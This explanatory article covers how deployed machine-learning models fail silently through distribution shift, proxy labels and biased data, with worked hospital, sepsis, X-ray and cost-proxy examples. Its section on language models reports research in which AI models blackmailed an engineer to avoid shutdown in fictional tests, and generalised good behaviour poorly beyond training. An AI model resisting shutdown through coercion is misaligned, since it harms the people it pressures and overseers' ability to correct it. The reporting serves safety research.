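# Distribution shift, proxy objectives and biased data: AI failures that operators without technical training may not recognise

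## What a machine-learning model is trained to do, and who runs it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted to fit past cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will get worse, employers use them to rank job applicants, and welfare offices use them to choose which claims to check. A model in use can keep producing answers at the normal speed and in the normal format while more and more of them are wrong. One possible cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data the model was trained on and the data it now processes. Another is a proxy objective, something easy to measure that the developers trained the model to predict in place of what people cared about. A third is training data that represented some people badly, which can lead to algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse errors or outcomes for one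 group than for another.

Most of the people who act on these answers are nurses, recruiters or caseworkers with no training in how the models work. Whether they can notice a failure depends on what they can observe, which depends on how developers build the model and how its performance is measured.

### Fitting a hospital risk score

eCARTv5 is a score that warns ward staff when an adult patient is likely to deteriorate. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it for hospital use. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe how they built it from 901,491 past admissions to seven Illinois hospitals. They cut each stay into eight-hour blocks. For the start of each block they assembled 97 input features, among them age, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results, the time of day and what nurses had written in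 the chart. Each block also got a label, the recorded answer that the model has to predict: did the patient die on the ward or move to intensive care during those hours?

Fitting means searching for a function f that turns the features x into a probability close to the label y. eCARTv5 uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small yes/no flowcharts, each built to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The search uses a number called the loss to measure how bad a prediction is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes log loss as a common choice. If the patient deteriorates, the log loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave. A prediction of 0.9 then gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

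Churpek and colleagues scaled the output to run from 0 to 100 and examined two scores at which the system raises an alert, 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. A score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance of deterioration. When the team tested the model on 1,769,461 admissions at 21 other hospitals, deterioration followed within 24 hours for only 9.0% of the readings at or above 93.

Where to put the threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and fitting the model does not determine that. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The usual advice is to operate extensively when the estimate is above 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to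 40%.

### Measuring how well it works

Suppose a hospital runs a risk score on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate. (Up to 5% of inpatients do, according to Churpek and colleagues.) With invented but plausible numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Deteriorates | Stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

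Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the score flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 30 of 125, or 24%. About three in four alarms are false even though the system is working as designed. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the score classifies 885 patients correctly, while a rule that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly.

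Van Calster and colleagues stress that sensitivity is calculated from the patients who deteriorated, and PPV from the alarms. Sensitivity is the share of those patients whose scores had set off an alarm, while PPV is the share of alarms that were followed by deterioration. The nurse who answers alarms therefore learns something about PPV, one patient at a time, but almost nothing about sensitivity, because the 20 missed patients set off no alarm.

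Two scores can match on one measure and differ widely on another. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. Two of them were eCARTv5 and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes from the leading US vendor of hospital records software. At thresholds where each caught about half of the deteriorations, positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were correct, was 17.3% for eCARTv5 and 6.3% for Epic's score. The National Early Warning Score, which can be calculated without a computer, reached 9.5%. AgileMD, the company behind eCART, is listed among the author affiliations, which is a reason for some caution about the size of eCART's lead but less of a reason to doubt that the simple score beat Epic's.

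These figures all change with the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. eCARTv5 reached 0.834 at the 21 outside hospitals. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, though the model would then advise against extensive surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer.

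Catching that kind of error requires checking calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the event happens. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an excellent AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

### What training minimises and what people want

Written out, fitting looks for the f that makes this quantity as small as possible:

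$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here n is the number of training cases, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the features and label of case i, and ℓ is the loss. Training minimises the average loss over records that already exist. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on models that do badly for some groups, uses the standard name for this procedure, empirical risk minimisation.

What a hospital wants is closer to this, for every group g of its patients:

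$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{cases in use, group } g}\big[\,H\big(f(x),\,y^{*}\big)\,\big]\ \text{ is small}$$

$y^{*}$ is the true outcome, which may differ from the recorded one. $H$ is the harm that follows when staff act on the score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the patients who arrive once the system is running. The two expressions share little besides $f$.

A low loss is evidence that a model predicts well, but showing that its use benefits people requires separate evidence. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that even a model with good discrimination or calibration after deployment can leave patients worse off. They describe harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. If a low estimate of survival leads doctors to withhold a treatment, the deaths that follow make the estimate look accurate.

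The cases a model meets in use can also differ from those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) treats the training set as a stand-in for an unknown distribution, and notes that the training set gives zero probability to kinds of cases nobody collected. In the eCARTv5 study, 32% of the training patients were Black, against 14% in the outside hospitals, and sepsis was less common in training (27% against 36%). The model still performed adequately in the three outside health systems, with an AUROC between 0.807 and 0.872, but nothing in the training formula guaranteed that.

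The two expressions also differ in their target, which is y in one and $y^{*}$ in the other. eCARTv5's label counts every transfer from a ward to intensive care, because Churpek and colleagues could not separate unexpected transfers from planned ones. A patient whose surgeons had always planned the transfer therefore counts as having deteriorated. This mismatch is mild, but it would be serious if, for example, a developer used the cost of a patient's care to represent how ill the patient is.

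The last difference concerns the words "for every group". *Representation Matters* (2021) describes the overall loss as an average of each group's loss, weighted by group size. If one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, cutting the large group's loss by 0.01 lowers the average by 0.009, while cutting the small group's loss by 0.05 lowers it by only 0.005. When training has to choose between the two, it will favour the large group. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that once a model has minimised the average, any alternative of the same kind with different group losses is worse for at least one group. Lowering the small group's loss then means raising the large group's, and somebody has to decide to accept that.

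### Why these failures are silent

A trained model returns a number for almost any input, including a bad one. When a patient's chart has no new value for a feature, eCARTv5 usually carries the last one forward. If the chart has never had a value, eCARTv5 treats the feature as missing and still computes a score. One of the three outside health systems had more gaps in its respiratory-rate trends than the others, and the scores there still fell between 0 and 100.

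*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks that the service runs consistently, from functionality monitoring, which checks that the system still works as intended. A server dashboard covers only operational monitoring, so it can stay green even when the system no longer works as intended. Checking functionality requires comparing the system's answers with true outcomes, which are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to research the report cites.

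Predictions that a ward patient will deteriorate are easy to check, because the outcome is known within a day. Even so, if a nurse responds to an alarm and prevents the crisis by treating the patient, the record looks just like that of a false alarm. A model that predicts whether a patient will develop cancer within five years takes five years to check. An employer that uses a model to screen applicants never finds out how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

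Daily experience is a poor guide to how often alarms are right. At the 24% PPV in the table above, a nurse who answers ten alarms has a more than one in four chance of finding at most one real emergency, so a bad week is little evidence that the model has got worse. Even if the PPV fell by half, the nurse would need to record a long run of alarms to tell.

It is hard to say how common silent failures are. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls a failure silent when no alert fires and people discover it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. By that definition, 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents were silent. This supports the claim that silent failure is ordinary, but it cannot supply a rate, because one independent researcher classified a small collection of incidents that focuses on language-model systems and necessarily omits failures nobody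 discovered. Bajaj also separates failures that leave no trace in any signal available to the people running the system from those that a known check would have revealed if someone had installed it, a difference that matters for blame. Bajaj puts most of the failures from drift in the second group.

### Developer, deployer and operator

The developer is the organisation that builds and trains the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, an employer or a welfare office. The operator is the person who works with its outputs.

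In hospitals, the developer and the deployer are often different organisations. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 70% of which used AI to predict risks for inpatients. Many hospitals with predictive AI had models from more than one source: 74% had models from the vendor of their records software, 68% from another company and 55% had some of their own.

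| | Training data | Label definition | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Holds it or has access to it | Chooses it | Measures them in testing; needs the deployer's data to follow them in use |
| Deployer | Rarely sees it, unless it built the model | Finds it in the documentation, if the developer supplies it | Receives the developer's figures; has local ones only if it runs its own check |
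| Operator | Does not see it | Usually sees only a name, such as "deterioration risk" | Sees single alerts, without totals |

Many deployers do not run that check. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites survey figures in which 70.7% of the hospitals that had adopted AI assessed it for accuracy and 56.9% for bias.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) collects cases that show what the gaps lead to. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service, which ran English exams for international students in the UK, used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. The system classed 97% of all the tests as suspicious. The Home Office had to act on the results but lacked the expertise to validate them, and it began cancelling visas. Idaho cut disability assistance using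 a formula built on faulty records, and told people who asked about the method that it was a trade secret. Even the staff who reviewed appeals could not guard against the formula's mistakes, because they regarded questioning the quality of a result as "beyond my authority and my expertise".

Sometimes the information operators need exists but does not reach them. After a civil liberties group found that Amazon's face recognition product had wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to mugshots, Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%, not the default 80% that the group had used. Raji and colleagues found that the advice to raise it was in manuals that users did not read, and at least one police client said it had not known about the change.

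Highly educated operators can also be in this position. A doctor can examine the patient behind an alarm and judge, often better than the score, whether that patient is ill. Judging the score itself requires the outcomes of hundreds of patients, flagged and unflagged, along with the label definition and some statistics. Medical training does not supply these, and neither does a general awareness of the risks. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, 62% were concerned that AI might replicate human biases. A doctor can share that concern without being able to tell whether the score used on their ward misses more patients from one group than from another.

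## How a change in the data makes a working model fail

### Three types of shift

Suppose a hospital could list every combination of features x and outcome y, and say how common each one is among its patients. That list is the joint distribution, P(x, y). Probability theory offers two ways to split it:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y | x) is how likely the outcome is for a patient with those inputs. P(y) is how common the outcome is overall, and P(x | y) is the mix of inputs among patients with the outcome and among those without it. Each type of distribution shift is named after the part that changes.

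In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, if a hospital opens a ward for elderly patients, staff will use its risk score on many more 85-year-olds, but an 85-year-old with a given set of vital signs is as likely to deteriorate as before.

In prevalence shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Flu is more common in January than in July among people who see a doctor about a cough, but it causes the same symptoms in both months.

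In concept shift, the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(y | x), changes. After interest rates rise, people with variable-rate loans default more often than people with the same income and debts did a year earlier. A model trained on last year's borrowers will underestimate the risk that this year's borrowers default.

These types overlap, because prevalence shift also changes P(y | x). For example, a cough is stronger evidence of flu in January, when flu is more common. Statisticians treat prevalence shift separately from concept shift because a simple formula corrects for it. If a model trained at 10% prevalence puts a patient's risk at 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. When prevalence falls to 2%, those odds must be multiplied by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old, (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.10/0.90), which is about 0.18. The correct risk is now about 16%. Concept shift has no such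 formula, and correcting for it usually requires new cases with known outcomes.

Covariate shift would do little harm to a model that had learned P(y | x) correctly for every input. Real models only approximate it, and they tend to be least accurate on kinds of input that had few examples in the training data. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three image classifiers to name the type of scene in an aerial photograph, then tested them on two other collections of photographs from different places. They used only categories that the collections shared, so the right answers meant the same thing throughout. Accuracy was 97% to 99% on unseen images from the original collection and 84% to 93% on the others. In the worst case, the error rate rose from 1.8% to 15.6%. The collections differ in several ways,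 so nobody can tell which difference caused the drop in accuracy.

### New places, passing time and broken pipelines

Knowing the type of shift does not tell a deployer what caused it, and the remedy depends on the cause.

A shift between places exists from the first day. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere has different patients, laboratory equipment and habits of ordering tests. It can measure the effect before launch by running the model on its own past records. A shift over time happens after that check, as doctors adopt new treatments, a new virus spreads or a government changes who can claim a benefit. The test that the model passed two years ago then becomes steadily weaker evidence that it still works.

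Sometimes the deployer causes the shift. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company with one model that predicts which customers will leave and another that chooses which offer to send them. If staff change their policy on whom to contact, the second model has to choose offers for different customers, possibly of a kind it cannot handle.

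Faults can also arise in the data pipeline, the chain of programs that collects the features, converts them and delivers them to the model. These faults change the records even though the people have stayed the same. In the example from Leest and colleagues, errors in reading the activity logs make customers look less active than they are, and a failed overnight job leaves the model using old figures.

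A simple range check will catch some of these faults but miss others. If a hospital's software starts to send temperatures in Fahrenheit, a normal 37 becomes 98.6, and the check will reject it because no patient could have a temperature of 98.6°C. But if the software starts to send weights in pounds, a 70 kg patient's weight arrives as 154. Some adults do weigh 154 kg, so the value can pass the check, and the model will then score the patient using more than twice their real weight.

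A missing field can be even harder to notice, because many systems, including the deterioration score eCARTv5, fill the gap. In the Berlin sepsis test described below, the researchers carried forward a patient's earlier value or, if there was none, used the average from the training data, which is common practice. Their model also received a flag for each missing value. Without such flags, a model whose laboratory feed had failed would treat every new patient's missing results as average.

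Leest and colleagues point out that all these causes can look alike to the people monitoring a system. Suppose customers seem less active this month. The company may have more customers from a less active age group (a change in the mix), customers of every age may have lost interest (a change in behaviour), or a program may be dropping records. Retraining the model makes sense in the first two cases, but in the third it builds the program's fault into the model.

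### When the condition becomes rarer

Prevalence shift can change what an alarm means while the model works exactly as before. Take a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and write π for prevalence. The positive predictive value is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{0.80\,\pi}{0.80\,\pi+0.10\,(1-\pi)}$$

The top line counts the true alarms, and the bottom line adds the false ones. For 10,000 patients the numbers are:

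| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Non-cases flagged | 900 | 980 |
| All alarms | 1,700 | 1,140 |
| PPV | 47% | 14% |

Nearly half the alarms were correct before the change, and about one in seven is correct after it. The proportion fell because there are now far fewer true cases to trigger alarms, while the number of false alarms has hardly changed.

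The software is the same, and so are its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. Accuracy rises slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%, because there are more non-cases to classify correctly. A nurse who noticed that most alarms were now false might report that the model had got worse, while an engineer who measured its sensitivity and specificity would find no change in either. Both would be right about what they had observed. The threshold may no longer be appropriate, because there are now six false alarms for every true one, up from about one.

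A fall like this can happen without an epidemic ending, for example when a hospital extends a model from its sickest wards to all its patients. In practice sensitivity and specificity would probably change as well, since the cases on ordinary wards may be milder and harder to detect. The calculation holds both fixed to show the effect of prevalence alone.

### Shortcuts

Some models do badly in a new place because they rely on a feature that predicted the label in the training data only by coincidence. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and a well-known example comes from chest X-rays.

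*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) uses 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia labels were attached to 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Once the researchers pooled the images from these two, knowing which hospital an image came from was enough to make a good guess at its label.

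The images also contained clues to which hospital they came from. For example, technicians place a small metal marker on the X-ray to distinguish left from right, and the marker's look and position vary between hospitals. A neural network trained to identify the hospital from the images was right more than 99.9% of the time.

Training leads a model to use any feature that lowers its average loss. With these pneumonia rates and the number of images from each hospital, a model that gave every image the overall pneumonia rate as its probability would have an average log loss of about 0.33. A model that ignored the lungs and gave each image its hospital's pneumonia rate would lower that to about 0.22. The training formula counts this improvement the same as one that comes from recognising infected lungs.

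Testing on unseen images from the same two hospitals did not expose the problem, because hospital and pneumonia were linked in those images too. The pneumonia model's AUROC on them was 0.931, but ranking them by hospital alone gave 0.861. On images from the third system, in Indiana, the model's AUROC was 0.815. Pneumonia looks much the same in Indiana, but the images there lacked the traces of New York or the National Institutes of Health that had helped the model.

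*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes a later, more extreme case of the same problem. It examines models trained on COVID-positive images from one source and negative images from another. Anything that distinguished the sources, such as text printed on the image, therefore also predicted the disease.

Training on data from more hospitals can create the coincidence it is meant to remove. If a second hospital has a different rate of disease from the first, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps predict its label, which is impossible when all the data come from one hospital. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, combined chest X-ray datasets in pairs and looked at the group of patients for whom each model did worst. In 43% of the settings they tried, a model trained on two hospitals did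 worse for that group than a model trained on one.

### Two sepsis models in new hospitals

Many developers have tried to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment saves lives. Two recent external validations, which are tests on data from a place or time not used in training, had very different results.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of US intensive-care records. Every hour, the network uses 52 features to estimate the chance that sepsis will begin within six hours. Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin ran the network, without retraining it, on 40,132 stays in eight of the hospital's intensive-care units from 2012 to 2021. Its AUROC was 0.84 on unseen US patients and 0.67 in Berlin.

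To work out what this would mean on a ward, the researchers set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis onsets and silenced repeat alarms for four hours. A patient without sepsis then set off an alarm about once every 17 hours in the US and about once every 7 hours in Berlin.

The higher prevalence of sepsis in Berlin, at 10.3% of stays against 5.6%, does not explain the drop, because on its own it would have raised the PPV and left the AUROC unchanged. The correction formula for prevalence would not have helped. The researchers made the model's probabilities reasonably accurate by refitting them to Berlin outcomes, but this kind of refitting does not improve how a model ranks patients.

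The label is a better candidate. Under the standard definition, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection, and researchers infer the suspicion from antibiotics combined with a laboratory culture. The Berlin records had no culture results, so the team instead required at least three days of antibiotics. Only 74% of the US sepsis patients had received antibiotics for that long, so about a quarter of the cases the network had learned to predict would not have counted as sepsis under the Berlin rule. Even a perfect predictor of the US label would therefore have made mistakes in Berlin.

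Treatment also differed. Patients received drugs that raise blood pressure in 43% of the Berlin stays and 13% of the US ones, so the same blood pressure reading may have meant different things in the two places.

Some of the drop occurred because the US test overstated the network's performance. Patients without sepsis are usually stable in the hours before they leave intensive care, so those hours were easy to rank as low risk, which raised the network's US score. When the researchers ended these patients' records earlier, at times matched to the onset of sepsis in other patients, the US AUROC fell by 0.06 and the Berlin AUROC barely changed. This narrowed the gap from 0.17 to 0.11, which is still large.

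The network may also have relied on shortcuts. The flags for missing values show which tests staff had ordered. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so the flags carry real information, but ordering habits differ between hospitals. The team also checked predictions up to 100 hours before onset, when there should be little sign of sepsis to detect. In Berlin the AUROC fell towards 0.5, but it stayed higher on the US data, possibly because the network had learned patterns specific to the US records. A simple logistic regression, which did worse than the network on US patients, matched or beat it in Berlin for some prediction windows. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the team did not repeat the test without the flags, and earlier studies disagree about whether such flags make models perform worse at new hospitals.

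Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University in North Carolina, did much better. Duke trained it on hospital visits from October 2014 to December 2015 and has used it in routine care since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

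The comparison with the model's performance at its original site is less clear, because the preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* gives the original AUROC as 0.882 in one passage and 0.83 in another, and reports 0.943 for a later period at Duke. Whichever figure is used, performance did not drop nearly as much as in Berlin. The four sites all belong to one health system, Summa Health, so they are closer to one new setting than to four. The test was also retrospective, so it could not show whether patients would benefit.

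At a threshold where one alarm in five was right, Sepsis Watch caught between 61.2% and 76.2% of sepsis cases at three of the emergency departments. At the fourth, which was not attached to a hospital, it caught only 27.0%, even though its AUROC of 0.960 was the highest of the four. A low rate of sepsis would produce this combination. The model can rank patients very well, but if almost nobody has sepsis, too many alarms are false unless staff set the threshold so high that the model misses most cases. A manager who compared the sites by AUROC alone would have picked this one as the best place to use the model.

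### Why some transfers hold

The distance between hospitals is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will fall. In earlier work by the developers of the US-trained network, the AUROC of similar models fell by 0.07 and 0.09 on two European collections of intensive-care records, and by 0.10 on another American one. The age of the training data is not a sufficient guide either, since Duke's was at least four years old when Sepsis Watch was applied to the Ohio patients, in the middle of a pandemic.

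Variety in the training data may help. eCARTv5 was trained on data from seven hospitals and performed adequately at 21 others. But Sepsis Watch was trained on data from a single hospital and also performed well elsewhere, and the chest X-ray results show that adding data from more hospitals can make a model perform worse.

A stable label seems to matter more. Valan and colleagues labelled the Ohio records with a fixed rule. A patient counted as having sepsis if three things occurred together: at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse; an order for a blood culture; and evidence of organ damage, such as low blood pressure. The model already receives most of these measurements, so its task is largely to predict whether they will cross fixed limits in the next 12 hours. That relation can vary less between hospitals than a doctor's decision to continue antibiotics for three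 days. The rule's stability does not show that it identifies the patients doctors would diagnose with sepsis.

How well a model works in a new hospital also depends on how difficult its task is. In an emergency department (3.4% of the Ohio visits led to sepsis), a model can do well by separating very ill people from those with a sprained ankle. In intensive care everyone is very ill, so the model has to separate sepsis from other emergencies that resemble it. A model with an easy task can lose some of its signal in a new hospital and still rank patients well. Performance also varies with the mix of patients. The widely used Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

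The Berlin and Ohio studies differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters. A hospital can find out how well a model will work on its own patients only by testing it on them, not from a published AUROC.

### Language models

Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nobody can usefully write down P(x, y) for them, because the input can be almost any text and often no single answer is right. They are still vulnerable to shift, because a model that behaves well in situations like those in its training may behave differently in others.

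In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in Anthropic's own model, Claude, largely to a gap in its training. Nearly all the examples meant to teach Claude to behave well were ordinary chats, but in the tests Claude was acting as an agent, meaning it could use software tools to do things. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the chat examples, harmful behaviour in the tests fell substantially, even though the tools were useless for the tasks in those chats.

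They also tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios like the test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declines an unethical way to reach its goal. The average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

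Training on another set of examples generalised better to situations unlike the training data. In these examples the user, rather than Claude, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer that fits its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these examples improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The resulting model also had the best score on the audits' overall measure of bad behaviour.

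Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating it. But the quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%. So the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving better answers.

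A good test result can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. As with the X-rays, a test that resembles the training data cannot show what the model will do elsewhere.

One reason is that many different rules fit the same examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical training on good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had trained on beforehand.

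The evidence on such documents is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and gains of this kind survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of the documents tended to disappear after the model's later training in reasoning, and that on realistic chat and agent tests it made little difference whether the documents showed well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The companies used different models and documents, and OpenAI calls its results early, so both findings may be right.

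In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed only that some carefully made training data carries over. A company that has watched an assistant behave well in chat therefore has only weak evidence about what it will do once it can send emails and change files.

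## How a model can succeed at the wrong target

A model can fail even on cases exactly like its training data. This happens when developers train it on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and doing well on the proxy does not achieve that goal. Standard tests rarely catch the problem because they usually measure performance on the proxy.

### Why developers use proxies

A predictive model needs a label for every past case, but often nobody has recorded the thing that matters. *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024) gives the example of health systems that want to know which patients will need the most care. No dataset has a variable called "future health needs", but insurers record what each patient costs, so developers predict cost instead.

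Other goals take too long to measure. A company that runs a chatbot may want its users to be better off in a year, but today it can only find out whether they liked the last answer.

People may also disagree about what the goal is. Two doctors can differ over whether a patient with heart failure is sicker than one with severe depression, but a developer who wants to rank patients by sickness has to pick one column of numbers to train on. Data scientists call this step problem formulation, and it is easy to mistake for a minor technical choice. Developers of sepsis alarms make this choice when they define sepsis. Models used in policing and recruitment often learn from arrests as a stand-in for crime and from past hiring decisions as a stand-in for good work.

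Proxies go wrong in two ways. In a risk score, the label may differ from the goal before training starts, and the model learns the label. When developers train a system to raise some measure, such as users' approval of a chatbot, the measure may track the goal well at first but diverge from it as training pushes the measure higher.

### A cut-off on cost

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra help to its sickest patients, and every patient's need for care is a whole number from 1 to 10. Nobody at the hospital knows these numbers. Care for patients in group A costs 1,000 per unit of need. Patients in group B are just as ill, but they live further from clinics and see fewer specialists, so their care costs 700 per unit. The hospital buys a model that predicts cost and offers help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least 7,000. The patients in bold qualify:

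| Need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6,000 | 4,200 |
| 7 | **7,000** | 4,900 |
| 8 | **8,000** | 5,600 |
| 9 | **9,000** | 6,300 |
| 10 | **10,000** | **7,000** |

Patients in group A qualify at need level 7 or above, but patients in group B qualify only at level 10. If each group has 100 patients at every level, the programme takes 400 people from group A and 100 from group B.

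The model in this example predicts every cost exactly, so its error is zero in both groups and its AUROC for identifying patients who cost 7,000 or more is a perfect 1. An auditor who checked its cost predictions group by group would find nothing wrong. The auditor could detect the unequal treatment only by comparing the scores with need, and the hospital bought the model because it had no record of need.

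A less accurate cost model would have treated the groups more equally. Suppose a model could work out each patient's need from their diagnoses but could not tell group A from group B. If the groups were the same size, its best estimate would be 850 per unit of need, and patients in both groups would qualify at need 9. Its cost predictions would be wrong by 150 per unit, so training would move it towards the exact model as soon as the inputs revealed the group. Last year's bills would be enough, since a patient with need 7 and a bill of 4,900 must belong to group B. Deleting group membership from the data therefore does little good if past costs stay in. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs matters in a real algorithm when the label is biased.

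### Choosing patients for extra care

The best-known study of a flawed proxy, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses more attention from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctor. They are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

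Researchers who study commercial algorithms usually lack access to the data behind them, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the label (the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict) and the patients' medical records. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified for enrolment any patient who scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who were to consider whether the programme would help.

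Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. If R is the score and H is the patient's health in the year it covers, an unbiased algorithm would satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[H\mid R,\ \text{Black}]=\mathbb{E}[H\mid R,\ \text{white}]$$

They measured H first by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, then with blood tests and blood pressure readings. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier medical studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in death rates.

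When the researchers compared the scores with costs instead, the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 over the year and white patients $4,995. The algorithm was predicting costs, as its developer had designed it to do. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A smaller share of the spending on them went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis.

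The data do not show why, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it hard to get to a clinic even with insurance, and that discrimination and distrust also contribute. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, in which those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

The study's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

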